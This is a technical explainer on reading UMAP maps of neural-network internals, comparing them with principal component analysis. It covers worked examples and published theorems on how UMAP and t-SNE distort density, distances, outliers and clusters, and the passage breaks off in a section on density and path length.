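# Reading structure from UMAP plots of neural network internals, and checking them with principal-component lines

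## Vectors from inside a model, and two ways to draw them

UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection) is an algorithm that draws high-dimensional vectors as points in two or three dimensions. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) introduced it as a general tool for large tables of measurements, and it is now common in fields such as single-cell biology and human genetics. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work on the inside, use it to look for structure in vectors they read out of a network. In this report, "map" means the picture UMAP produces, and "original space" means the space the vectors came from, which may have sixteen dimensions or several thousand.

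Such maps can look organized. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) collected sixteen numbers for each of 260,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes as units) and plotted them with UMAP. The plot shows a long, thin body. Partway through training, a cluster of spacing tokens stands apart from it. By the end of training, the body has coloured stripes because tokens of the same kind, such as word endings or numbers, lie together.

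A plot like this, with a long striped body and an island beside it, could have different explanations. The network may have separate machinery for the tokens on the island. Or the body may be long because one direction in the data outweighs all the others, and striped because different kinds of token happen to sit at different points along that direction, while the island would vanish under another setting of the algorithm. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of what the vectors are and what UMAP does to them. It also helps to compare UMAP with principal component analysis, an older and much simpler method.

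### What the vectors are

Model internals are numbers that a researcher reads from inside a trained network and collects into one vector per input or feature. These vectors form the rows of a table, and each column holds one measured quantity.

The most familiar kind is the activation vector, the list of numbers a layer outputs as the network processes an input. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is itself a vector, so in a table of these directions, a row stands for a learned feature instead of an input. Researchers have published maps of both activation vectors and dictionary directions. The sixteen numbers that Wang and colleagues use are per-component responses, or susceptibilities. They describe how each of the model's sixteen attention heads (the parts that carry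 information from one token to another) responds when one token in its context gets more weight in the data.

The meaning of closeness between two points depends on the table. Neighbouring activation vectors belong to inputs that the network represents similarly at one layer. Neighbouring feature directions belong to features that push the activations in similar ways, whether or not they are ever active on the same input. Neighbouring susceptibility vectors belong to tokens that produce similar patterns of response across the heads. UMAP and principal component analysis use only the numbers in the table, not what they represent.

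### Why no plane can keep all the distances

Suppose each of sixteen tokens moves a different attention head by one unit and leaves the other fifteen alone. Any two of these tokens differ by one unit in exactly two columns, so every pair is √2 apart. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another (the corners of an equilateral triangle), and at most four can in three-dimensional space. Any algorithm that draws the sixteen tokens in two or three dimensions must therefore get some of the distances wrong.

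Real data often come close to this. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by McInnes, explains that distances between high-dimensional vectors tend to be all similar, and that two dimensions cannot reproduce them in any useful way. One of its examples uses 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve every distance, large or small, gave a fuzzy cloud, and principal component analysis did little better. UMAP separated the paragraphs into recognizable topics, such as video games and mathematics.

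*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) warns that linear methods, when used to reduce data to two or three dimensions, tend to destroy the salient structure and show artefacts unrelated to the data. A drawing method therefore has to choose what to keep. Principal component analysis keeps as much variance as a flat projection can, while UMAP keeps neighbours.

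### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors spreads out the most. A small example shows every step. Take four inputs with two numbers each:

(9, 6), (1, 2), (4, 6), (6, 2)

The first step is to centre the points by subtracting the column averages, 5 and 4. This leaves (4, 2), (−4, −2), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to zero in each column.

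Next comes the covariance matrix, which records how much each column varies and how far the columns vary together. The variance of the first column is (16 + 16 + 1 + 1)/4 = 8.5. That of the second is 4. The covariance, which is the average product of the two columns, is (8 + 8 − 2 − 2)/4 = 3. The matrix is therefore

C = [ 8.5  3 ; 3  4 ]

The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, meaning the directions that it stretches without turning. Multiplying C by (2, 1) gives (20, 10), which points in the same direction and is 10 times as long. Multiplying C by (−1, 2) gives (−2.5, 5), which is 2.5 times as long. The factors 10 and 2.5 are the eigenvalues, and each equals the variance of the data along its direction. The direction (2, 1) has the larger variance, so it is PC1, and (−1, 2) is PC2.

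The total variance is 10 + 2.5 = 12.5, which equals the sum of the two column variances. PC1 accounts for 10/12.5 = 80% of it and PC2 for 20%. These shares are the explained variance of the components.

A PCA plot shows scores, which are the positions of the inputs along the components. Each score is the dot product of an input's centred vector with an eigenvector scaled to length 1. The four inputs have PC1 scores of 4.47, −4.47, 0 and 0, and PC2 scores of 0, 0, 2.24 and −2.24. The signs are arbitrary, because (−2, −1) would serve as PC1 just as well as (2, 1) and would mirror the plot. So when a researcher reports which tokens lie at the "positive end" of a component, the meaningful part is which tokens lie at opposite ends.

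With sixteen columns the procedure is the same, except that the matrix is sixteen by sixteen and there are sixteen components, all at right angles. A flat plot shows the first two and drops the other fourteen. No other linear projection onto a plane preserves more variance, as de Bodt and colleagues note, but two components can still hold very little of it. The first two held 6.6% of the variance in the Wikipedia example, 5.8% in a collection of 3,450 human genotypes, and 49.1% in 23,800 cells from the mouse brain. The table of Wang and colleagues is extreme by comparison, with 95.19% in PC1 and another 2.62% in PC2.

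### Standardizing the columns

Variance depends on units. If the first column of the small example were recorded in units a tenth as large, its entries would be ten times bigger and its variance a hundred times bigger. PC1 would then point almost exactly along that column and explain 99.7% of the total variance, even though the four inputs were the same. De Bodt and colleagues give the same warning about switching a feature from metres to millimetres.

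The usual remedy is to standardize the columns by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each has variance 1. The covariance matrix then becomes the correlation matrix. In the example, the original standard deviations are 2.92 and 2, and the correlation is 0.51. After standardizing, the components are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with 76% and 24% of the variance. The main direction now mixes the two columns equally, where before it mixed two parts of the first with one part of the second. A report that gives an explained variance is incomplete unless it says whether the columns were standardized.

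Standardizing keeps any single column from dominating just because its numbers are large. But it also gives an attention head that hardly responds to anything the same weight as one that responds strongly, so if the weak head's small variations are mostly noise, standardizing amplifies that noise. Wang and colleagues standardize their sixteen columns before they run UMAP.

When PC1 explains a very large share of the variance in standardized columns, the columns rise and fall together. If every pair among p standardized columns has the same positive correlation r, PC1 explains a share (1 + (p − 1)r)/p of the variance. For sixteen columns and a correlation of 0.95, this is 95.3%, almost exactly the share that Wang and colleagues report. Real correlations will not all be equal, but the formula gives a rough idea of how close such a table is to one-dimensional.

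The remaining 5% of the variance can still matter. Suppose that 1% of the inputs sit three units away from the rest along some direction, which is a clear separation because each standardized column has a standard deviation of one unit. The displacement adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 9 ≈ 0.09 to the variance along that direction. The total variance of sixteen standardized columns is 16, so the group accounts for about 0.56% of it, close to the third component in Wang and colleagues' table (0.58%). Because variance measures overall spread, a small group can be quite distinct while adding almost nothing to it, so a second way of drawing the data is useful.

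Subtracting the means, the first step in standardizing, shifts every vector by the same amount, so the distances between them stay the same. Dividing by the standard deviations, the second step, changes those distances and therefore which points UMAP treats as neighbours.

### How UMAP builds the neighbour graph

UMAP first builds a neighbour graph, a network of weighted links between each vector and its nearest neighbours in the original space. It then looks for a layout of that graph in two or three dimensions. McInnes and colleagues derive the procedure from algebraic topology, but their description of it as operations on a weighted graph is enough to follow it.

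For each point i, the algorithm finds the k nearest neighbours, usually by ordinary straight-line distance. The user chooses k, under the name n_neighbors. The link from i to a neighbour j, at distance d(i, j), then gets the weight

w(i→j) = exp( −max(0, d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ )

Each point i has its own ρᵢ and σᵢ. The offset ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour always has weight 1. The scale σᵢ controls how quickly the weights fall off beyond that distance. The algorithm searches for the σᵢ that makes the weights of the links from i add up to log₂(k), a target McInnes and colleagues chose by experiment. The sum is 3.91 for k = 15 and 5.49 for k = 45, the setting Wang and colleagues use.

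For a point with k = 4, the weights must add up to log₂(4) = 2. If its four neighbours lie at distances 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the offset is 1, and a scale of 0.82 gives weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which sum to 2. If the neighbours are ten times farther away, at 10, 15, 20 and 25, the offset becomes 10 and the scale becomes 8.2, but the weights stay the same. They are also the same for neighbours at 100, 100.5, 101 and 101.5, so a point in a dense region can get the same links as a point in a very sparse one.

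In many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour may be very far away and its tenth nearest only slightly farther, according to *How UMAP Works*, a guide from umap-learn, the software package that implements the algorithm. Without the offset, many points would have hardly any connection to the rest. The offset makes the weights reflect the differences among the neighbours, but it also removes information about density. *Dimensionality Reduction Meets Network Science* (Chau, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two clusters that have the same number of points, one tightly packed and one sparse, which look about the same size in the map.

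The weights so far have a direction, and the two directions usually disagree. Point i may list j among its neighbours when j does not list i. If the two weights are p and q, UMAP replaces them with a single link of weight

p + q − pq

This is the probability that at least one of two independent events with probabilities p and q happens. Weights of 0.54 and 0.16 combine to 0.61. If only one of the two points has the other among its neighbours, the link keeps that one weight. If either weight is 1, the result is 1, so even the most distant outlier has a full-strength link to its nearest neighbour.

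That last property matters for islands. A point does not break away from the body merely by being far from it, because the algorithm ties it to something regardless. A separate island usually requires a group of points that find nearly all of their nearest neighbours within the group. Whether they do depends partly on k. A group of thirty points can supply all the neighbours its members need when k is 15, but when k is 45 the members have to link to points outside. (The software counts each point as its own first neighbour, as Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, mention, so k = 45 really means 44 others.)

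### How UMAP lays the graph out

The layout stage needs starting positions for the points. By default it uses a spectral layout, which takes coordinates from eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from the link weights. The eigenvectors it uses are those whose values change least across strong links, so points with many connections between them start out close together. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide* lists alternatives, including a random start and a start from the first principal components. The choice can matter because the optimization that follows has many local optima, and different starts can produce different maps.

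UMAP then needs a notion of similarity between points in the map. For two points at map distance d it uses

v = 1 / (1 + a·d^(2b))

The software picks the constants a and b to fit the setting min_dist, the distance below which two points count as fully similar. *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP* (Islam and Fleischer, 2025) gives a as 1.58 and b as 0.89 for the default settings. Two points then have a similarity of 0.97 at a distance of 0.1, 0.39 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 10. This curve is the same everywhere in the map, unlike the scale in the first stage.

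On paper, the goal is to make each map similarity v match the corresponding link weight w, by minimizing the cross-entropy

−Σ [ w·log v + (1 − w)·log(1 − v) ]

over all pairs of points. The term w·log v rewards putting linked points close together, so it acts as an attraction. The term (1 − w)·log(1 − v) rewards keeping unlinked points apart, so it acts as a repulsion.

With 260,000 points there are about 34 billion pairs, and computing the repulsion for every pair would take far too long, so UMAP samples them. On each pass it picks each link with a probability that depends on its weight and pulls the two ends together. For every pull it draws a few points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them. The steps are large at first and shrink to zero by the end.

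The spacing between neighbours in a map depends in good part on the shrinking step size. Islam and Fleischer found that, at the full initial step size, pulling together two points less than 1.07 apart makes them pass through each other and finish farther apart than they began. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, neighbouring points ended up 0.56 apart on average when the steps shrank and 1.71 apart when they did not.

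The sampling's larger effect, worked out by Damrich and Hamprecht, is to make the repulsion far weaker than in the formula while leaving the attraction unchanged. For an unlinked pair, the formula gives the repulsion a weight of 1, but in practice the weight is roughly m·log₂(k)/n, where n is the number of points and m is the number of random points per pull. With 260,000 points, k = 45 and the default m = 5, that is about 0.0001. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) gives essentially the same estimate and adds that the formula as originally stated produces too much repulsion when it is actually used.

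For a pair of points with attraction weight w and repulsion weight r, the layout's target similarity is w/(w + r). The target is 0.9999 for a strong link with w = 1, 0.999 for a weak link with w = 0.1, and 0 for an unlinked pair. The targets therefore lose nearly all the differences between link weights and reflect little more than which points are linked.

Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on data from cells of the roundworm *C. elegans* by inverting the weights, so that each point's most distant neighbour got the strongest link and its nearest got the weakest. The map looked much the same, if anything a bit tidier, which suggests that the exact weights don't matter much.

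The graph behind a map therefore still contains some of what the map leaves out. Chau and colleagues argue that analysts should keep the graph and study it directly, because it records the connections in the original space before the layout distorts them.

### The two settings that matter most

A user can adjust a few dozen options, but published maps mostly differ in n_neighbors and min_dist.

The n_neighbors parameter sets the scale at which UMAP analyses the data. Its default is 15, and the suggested range in umap-learn is 2 to 100. A small value brings out fine detail, but the graph tends to break into many small pieces, and McInnes and colleagues warn that the algorithm can then find structure in sampling noise. A large value connects the pieces and shows the broad arrangement, but averages out differences within a neighbourhood. An island that appears at only one value of n_neighbors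 is weak evidence about the model.

The other setting, min_dist (default 0.1), controls how tightly points can pack in the map. It doesn't affect the neighbour graph. A low value gives dense clumps and thin strands, and a high value spreads the same points out. McInnes and colleagues call it "an essentially aesthetic parameter", so a strand may look thin only because min_dist is low.

### What an axis means

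A direction in a PCA plot means the same thing everywhere. In the small example, moving one unit along PC1 adds 0.89 to the first number and 0.45 to the second, whether the move starts at the edge of the plot or in the middle. A component's entries show how much each column contributes to it. For the susceptibility table, they show which attention heads the component involves. It therefore makes sense to label the axis "PC1 (80%)".

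A UMAP axis has no such meaning. The quantity that UMAP minimizes depends only on distances between points in the map, so rotating or mirroring the finished map leaves that quantity unchanged. "Left" and "up" are therefore arbitrary, and De Bodt and colleagues recommend omitting the axis labels. UMAP also has no counterpart to the entries of a component, because it works from distances between rows and never refers back to individual columns.

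Rotating the map cannot fix this. UMAP can bend and stretch the data differently in different places, so a step along PC1 in the original space may go right in one part of the map, go up in another, or hardly move the point at all. The long axis of a body on the map therefore may not correspond to any single direction in the original space. Wang and colleagues try to check this with the black lines on their map. They place artificial points along a principal component in the original space and use UMAP to see where those points land.

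## Mathematical results on what the map loses

UMAP places the points of such a line, like all other points, according to the neighbour graph. The layout stage uses the links in this graph but not the distances behind them. If two datasets have the same graph and the layout starts from the same positions, they get the same map, however different they are otherwise. One can therefore find what a map loses by looking for changes to the data that leave the graph unchanged.

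### Density, distance and remoteness

For example, as noted earlier, a point's link weights stay the same if all its neighbours move ten times farther away, so the map cannot show whether a cluster was tight or loose. On real data, UMAP can even spread dense regions out and contract sparse ones, according to a finding by Narayan and colleagues that Damrich and Hamprecht cite. A large patch in a map of model internals may therefore simply contain many inputs, and its size does not imply that the network treats those inputs in varied ways.

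The distance between two groups can drop out altogether. Suppose every point finds its k nearest neighbours inside its own group, so that no links run between the groups. Moving one group from ten units away to a thousand changes no link, and so the original distance appears nowhere in the quantity that UMAP minimizes. Only repulsion acts between the groups. Its strength for a pair of points at map distance d is proportional to

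1 / (d·(1 + a·d^(2b)))

With the default curve, the repulsion between two points is about 380 times weaker at a distance of 10 than at a distance of 1. Once the groups are several units apart, they barely move, and the gap between them mostly reflects their starting positions. A few links between the groups would pull them together, but the target similarity is near 1 for almost every link, whether the link was short or long in the original space.

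A single remote point has links too. If it lies R units from the body of the data in the direction of a unit vector u, and R is large, its distance to a point y in the body is close to R − u·y. Its nearest neighbour is the body point with the largest u·y. The weight formula subtracts the distance to that neighbour, which cancels R. The links therefore depend on the point's direction and hardly at all on its distance, which matters for principal-component lines that run beyond the data.

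### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Mathematicians have proved more about t-SNE, a similar method published in 2008, than about UMAP. Like UMAP, t-SNE computes each point's similarities to the others on a scale fitted to that point, then searches for a layout in two or three dimensions that reproduces them. Unlike UMAP, it computes the similarities from squared distances, scales them to add up to 1, and uses a setting called perplexity instead of k.

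The share that point i gives to point j is

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i, j)²/2σᵢ²) / Σₗ exp(−d(i, l)²/2σᵢ²)

where the sum runs over all the other points l. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, build several theorems on one property of this formula. Add a constant c to every squared distance. The numerator and every term of the denominator then shrink by the same factor, exp(−c/2σᵢ²), which cancels. The shares do not change, so neither do the layouts that t-SNE can reach.

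A four-point example shows the consequence. A = (0, 0) and B = (0, 1) form one cluster, and C = (3, 0) and D = (3, 1) form another. The squared distances from A to B, C and D are 1, 9 and 10. If 2σ² = 4, A's shares for B, C and D are 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08.

The silhouette score is a common measure of how distinct clusters are. If a is a point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the point's score is (b − a)/max(a, b). A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Here a = 1 and b = 3.08 for every point, so the score is 0.68.

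Adding 99 to each squared distance changes the distances from A to 10, 10.39 and 10.44, and the four points then form an almost regular tetrahedron. The silhouette score falls to 0.04, but the shares are still 0.81, 0.11 and 0.08, so t-SNE cannot distinguish the two datasets.

Theorem 3 generalizes this example. For any dataset that has a silhouette score, and any factor ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset whose score is ε times as high and for which t-SNE has the same stationary layouts at every perplexity. (A layout is stationary when the gradient is zero, so the optimization does not move any point.) Corollary 4 shows that the same plot, with two clusters and a silhouette score of 1, is an optimal layout for some dataset at every score between 0 and 1. The proof starts from a dataset with half of its points on one spot and half on another, then adds larger and larger constants.

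Bergam and colleagues also built such "impostor" datasets from real data. They scaled down the squared distances between data points, added 1 to each, and used multidimensional scaling to recover vectors with those distances. When they did this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells, the new points were almost equidistant, but their t-SNE plot was practically the same as the original. The exact equality no longer holds if an analyst first reduces the vectors with PCA, a common preliminary step, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

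The clusters in the t-SNE plot reflect real neighbour relations. The impostor keeps all the distances in the same order, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before. An island is evidence that its members are one another's nearest neighbours, but a reader cannot tell from the plot whether the next group is three times as far away or 4% farther.

The property that makes t-SNE exaggerate weak clusters also lets it recover clusters buried in noise. If each of D columns contains independent noise with variance s², the noise adds roughly 2Ds² to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores this kind of constant. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. In one of their tests, the plot of two clusters stayed much the same as the number of dimensions rose from 250 to 4,000, although the distances became more and more alike.

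Conversely, Theorem 5 shows that nearly identical datasets can give different plots. For any two plots that t-SNE can produce for n points, and any tolerance, such as 1%, there are two datasets whose corresponding squared distances agree within that tolerance, with the first plot stationary for one dataset and the second plot stationary for the other. To prove this, Bergam and colleagues add constants to the squared distances until both datasets are close to a regular simplex, an arrangement in which all points are equidistant. They also made small changes to a 200-point simplex and got strikingly different plots.

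This instability is a danger when data points are nearly equidistant, as vectors with hundreds or thousands of weakly related columns can be. The table of Wang and colleagues as a whole is far from a simplex, because one component holds 95% of the variance and tokens at opposite ends of that component are much farther apart than tokens at the same end.

### Points far out and points in the middle

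Theorem 9 limits how far from the other points t-SNE can draw a single point. Bergam and colleagues measure this by the width of the widest empty strip that separates the point from the others, divided by the diameter of the others or by 1, whichever is larger. In a stationary t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio is at most about 3.27, whatever the input.

The proof compares attraction with repulsion. The shares a point gives to the others must add up to 1, however remote it is, so there is always a minimum pull towards them. If the point were too far away in the plot, that pull would exceed the repulsion and the layout would not be stationary. In practice the number rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

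Adding a point in the middle of a dataset can distort a t-SNE plot more than adding one far outside. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added one point at the overall mean, the clusters disappeared from the plot. This happens because, if many points are all one unit apart, each is only about 0.71 units from their centre, so a point added there becomes the nearest neighbour of all of them. Theorem 7 gives an exact example for the smallest perplexity, 1, in which adding a central point makes a dataset with a silhouette score of 0 and one with a score of 0.42 indistinguishable to t-SNE.

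The same contrast appeared in language-model vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 points near the middle of the data halved the silhouette score of the articles' topics in the plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not degrade the topic clusters.

### What carries over to UMAP

Bergam and colleagues prove their theorems only for t-SNE. UMAP uses plain distances where t-SNE uses squared ones, so adding a constant to the squared distances does change UMAP's weights, but the change can be tiny. For the four points above, with k = 3, the UMAP weights of A's links to B, C and D are 1, 0.31 and 0.28 before adding 99 to the squared distances, and 1, 0.31 and 0.27 after.

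Adding the same positive constant to every distance between distinct points leaves UMAP's link weights exactly unchanged, because the weight formula uses only the difference between each distance and the offset ρ. If 99 is added to the plain distances, those from A become 100, 102 and 102.16, and ρ also rises by 99. The weights stay the same, but the silhouette score falls from 0.68 to 0.02. Vectors with these larger distances exist for any set of distinct points, by the same classical criterion of Schoenberg that Bergam and colleagues use for squared distances. Data with almost no cluster separation by silhouette score can therefore produce the same neighbour graph as clearly clustered data, apart from the effects of rounding and any numerical safeguards in the software.

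Experiments with UMAP in the appendix of their paper agree with this. On the impostor version of the blood cell data, UMAP produced much the same clusters but in different places. On the slightly altered simplexes, it produced very different maps. This is expected because when points are equidistant, the smallest change determines which k of them count as neighbours.

A single central point disturbed UMAP less than t-SNE, although several could change the clusters' shapes considerably. One likely reason is how UMAP calibrates its link weights. When k is 15, the weights of a point's links add up to 3.91 and the link to its nearest neighbour has weight 1, so no single neighbour can account for much more than a quarter of the total. In t-SNE, one neighbour can account for nearly all of the total.

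UMAP may handle outliers worse than t-SNE does. Both methods hid them, but t-SNE often left them at the edge of a cluster, while UMAP tended to place them deep inside one. On the news articles, this could blur the topics. Someone who finds an odd token in the middle of a UMAP cluster should therefore check its distances in the original space before concluding that the network treats it as a typical member.

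No theorem like Theorem 9 covers this behaviour, but a rough calculation explains it. Suppose an outlier sits at map distance d from the rest of the data. Its links pull it inwards, and the randomly sampled points push it outwards. Using the effective repulsion weight given earlier, m·log₂(k)/n, the two forces balance when

a·d^(2b) = m

where m is the number of random points per pull. With the default settings d comes to about 1.9, a little over three times the average spacing between neighbours that Islam and Fleischer measured on MNIST. The rest of the data will not all lie at one distance, so the figure is only indicative. But the equation does not contain the outlier's original distance, and moving the outlier farther away in the original space would not change the answer.

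### Why ribbons become threads

Because the repulsion is so weak, linked points also end up closer together than their weights imply. Damrich and Hamprecht calculated that, on the roundworm data, the loss as originally stated gives the repulsion between two points an average weight of 0.9999, while the sampling never gives it more than 0.0043.

Damrich and Hamprecht ran UMAP on 1,000 points spread evenly over a flat ring, using the original positions as the starting layout for a two-dimensional map. The ring was already two-dimensional, so UMAP could have left every point where it was. Instead, it shrank the ring's width until little more than a thin circle remained. Uneven density cannot be the cause, because the points were spread evenly.

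This result scores about 70,200 on the stated loss, which is higher, and therefore worse, than the score of about 63,000 for a layout in which all the points are infinitely far apart. The sampling that makes UMAP fast also keeps it from spreading the points out this way, but it contracts the layout too much.

In the roundworm data, for example, seam cells clearly spread in two directions in a PCA plot, but UMAP draws them as almost a line. A thin strand in a UMAP plot may therefore be a broad band in the original space.

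### Neighbourhoods that do not fit in a plane

A better algorithm could avoid some of these losses, but others come from drawing the map in a plane. The sixteen tokens described earlier, which each move a different attention head by one unit, are 1.41 units from one another. A seventeenth token whose responses are the average of theirs is 0.97 units from each of them. If two tokens count as neighbours when they are less than 1.2 units apart, the average token has sixteen neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other.

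This arrangement does not fit in a plane. If all sixteen tokens lie within a distance r of the average token, at most five of them can be more than r apart from one another, because among any six, two must be separated by an angle of 60° or less as seen from the average token. In three dimensions the limit is twelve. Every map must therefore either move some tokens away from their true neighbour or place tokens that are not neighbours together.

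*Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) studies this problem for graphs in general. It requires linked points to be closer than some threshold r and unlinked points to be at least α·r apart, where an α below 1 allows some overlap. For nearly all graphs on n points, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to log n, even when overlap is allowed. If every point has the same small number of links, the growth is only slightly slower.

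In random graphs with many links inside clusters and few between them, the required dimension still grows with log n unless every cluster is completely linked internally. If α is greater than 1, it grows even when every cluster is completely linked.

The "barriers" in the title are real, but they are weak evidence about any one map. "Nearly all graphs" refers to graphs drawn at random, and neighbour graphs of real data are far more orderly. A chain of points, each linked to the next, fits easily in a plane. The explicit bounds are also loose. For a random graph with 260,000 points and 44 links at each, and with α = 1, the bound is about 2.3 on a scale (the doubling dimension) where the plane counts as 3. The theorem alone would therefore not rule out a faithful map of a table as large as that of Wang and colleagues. Finding out whether their neighbourhoods survive requires measurement, for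 instance counting how many of each token's nearest neighbours are still nearby in the map.

### Clusters that do appear

In contrast to these negative results, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* that t-SNE will show the clusters in a dataset made up of well-separated, roughly spherical clusters. They call a cluster fully visible if any two of its members are at most half as far from each other in the plot as either is from any point outside the cluster. If the distances within each cluster are nearly equal and the distances between clusters are somewhat larger, every cluster is fully visible with a probability of at least 99% over the random starting positions.

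For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, the required separation between centres is only about d^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, although each cluster has a radius of about d^(1/2). In 10,000 dimensions, that is a separation of the order of 10 for clusters of radius 100. A random linear projection onto the plane would need a separation of the order of the radius.

The guarantee is that clusters in the data appear in the plot. This does not contradict Corollary 4 of Bergam and colleagues, which concerns the opposite inference, from a clustered plot to strongly clustered data. It is also consistent with the results on neighbourhoods because, as Snoeck and colleagues point out, a plot can put every point in the right cluster and still give it the wrong neighbours within that cluster.

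The proof covers only early exaggeration, an opening phase in which t-SNE multiplies all attractions by some factor. For two clusters and 260,000 points, the theorem requires a factor well above 25,000, while the factor used in practice is usually 12.

*Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) studies the t-SNE layout with the lowest possible loss. For equidistant data, that layout puts all the points on the same spot, because equidistant points have equal similarities, and with more than three points a plane can reproduce equal similarities only if all the distances are zero. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, under suitable conditions, the lowest-loss layout puts nearly all of them in a tiny disc.

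Li and Mossel then removed a thin band around the sphere's equator, leaving two caps. By the reasoning of Arora and colleagues, t-SNE should separate the caps, but the layout with the lowest loss still crowds everything together. Numerical trials mostly showed both effects. The caps separated at a small scale, but the neighbourhoods within each cap were wrong. The plots also changed considerably after early exaggeration ended, so a proof about that phase does not necessarily apply to the finished plot.

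UMAP has no guarantee of comparable strength. Herrmann, Kazempour and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning*, write that UMAP's theory ensures a faithful approximation of the data's topology, meaning features such as separate pieces and holes. Wegmann (2026), in *The Theory behind UMAP?*, checked that theory line by line, corrected several errors, and found no formal theorem that the map preserves topology. Wegmann confirmed that the links built around each point match the theory, but no one has proved that the combined graph captures the topology or that the layout reproduces it as closely as possible.

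*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (Yang, 2026) comes closer to a guarantee. Spectral clustering finds groups from the eigenvectors of a graph's Laplacian, and it has well-understood guarantees for clearly separated groups. The equivalence in the title is exact only if a Gaussian curve replaces UMAP's usual similarity curve. For a simplified form of the usual curve (b = 1), it holds approximately when a·d² is much smaller than 1, where d is the distance between neighbouring points. With the default a of 1.58 and the average spacing of 0.56 on MNIST, a·d² is about 0.5, which is not very small. The result makes it plausible that groups with few links between them will appear as groups in a UMAP map, but doesn't prove it for the maps people actually make.

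In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, applying DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds clusters as dense regions, to UMAP coordinates recovered the known groups better than applying it to the original vectors. This held on both artificial and real datasets, and the results depended less on DBSCAN's settings. They attribute the improvement to UMAP's tendency to exaggerate the separation between clusters. This exaggeration helps because sorting points into groups requires knowing which points belong together, not the true width of the gaps.

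## Why a dominant direction of variance produces a long, striped body

UMAP discards the distances that make a cloud of points long, so a long body in a map needs a separate explanation. Wang and colleagues call the long, thin shape of their map "a direct consequence" of the large share of variance on PC1. That is plausible, but UMAP never computes a variance. A dominant component can shape the map only through the neighbour graph, by changing how many links it takes to get from one end of the data to the other.

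### Counting steps across the data

The layout's target similarity is close to 1 for nearly every link, so UMAP tends to draw links at similar lengths. Two points can lie far apart in the map only if many links separate them, and repulsion tends to stretch out chains of links. The length of a body therefore roughly reflects the number of links needed to cross the data. This is a heuristic, but it gives usable numbers.

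Take a rectangle 6 units long and 1 unit wide, with 6,000 points scattered evenly over it, so that each unit of area holds 1,000. A circle of radius r around a point contains about 1,000·πr² others. For k = 15, the neighbours fill a circle of radius

r = √(15 / 1,000π) ≈ 0.069

Crossing the rectangle lengthwise takes about 6/0.069 ≈ 87 steps, and crossing it sideways takes about 14. The map should therefore be about six times as long as it is wide. Raising k to 45 makes the steps √3 times longer, so the crossings take about 50 and 8 steps, and the proportions stay the same.

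PCA describes the same rectangle by its variances. Points spread evenly over a length L have variance L²/12, so the sides of length 6 and 1 give variances of 3 and 0.083, and PC1 explains 97.3% of the total. This percentage makes the rectangle seem more elongated than it is, because variance scales with the square of length, so a 36 to 1 ratio in variance is only 6 to 1 in length. The variances of the first two components in Wang and colleagues' table have almost exactly this ratio, so the rectangle is a reasonable stand-in for their data.

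The step argument works only if there are points all the way along the main direction, so a dominant component is not enough by itself. For example, if two round clusters in the plane each have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and their centres are 20 units apart, PC1 explains 99% of the variance. But no links run between the clusters, and UMAP draws two round islands.

The premise that links come out at similar lengths also has limits. Islam and Fleischer found that the standard deviation of the spacing between neighbours was three times the average on handwritten digits, and more than twice the average on images of clothing and on gene activity in cells. Most links were short, but some were very long. A rectangle already fits in a plane, so it should force fewer long links than these datasets do, but a step count is still only a rough guide.

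The body's width is less reliable than its length, because UMAP can make a band narrower, as it did with Damrich and Hamprecht's ring. The default starting layout and number of passes gave much the same result for that ring. A body 14 steps across may therefore come out much thinner than one-sixth of its length.

### Heads and bulges made by density

The steps are shorter where the points are denser. *Shortest path distance in random k-nearest neighbor graphs* (2012) gives the exact relation for graphs whose links all count equally, which is close to what UMAP's layout uses. As the number of points and the number of neighbours grow, the number of links on the shortest path between two points approaches, apart from a constant factor, the smallest possible value of

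∫ p^(1/d) ds

over all routes between them, where p is the density of the points and d is the dimension of the data. In a plane, each stretch of a route counts in proportion to the square root of the density there. For the even rectangle the formula gives 87 steps again. The theorem's explicit error bounds guarantee nothing at k as low as 15, so the figure is still an estimate.

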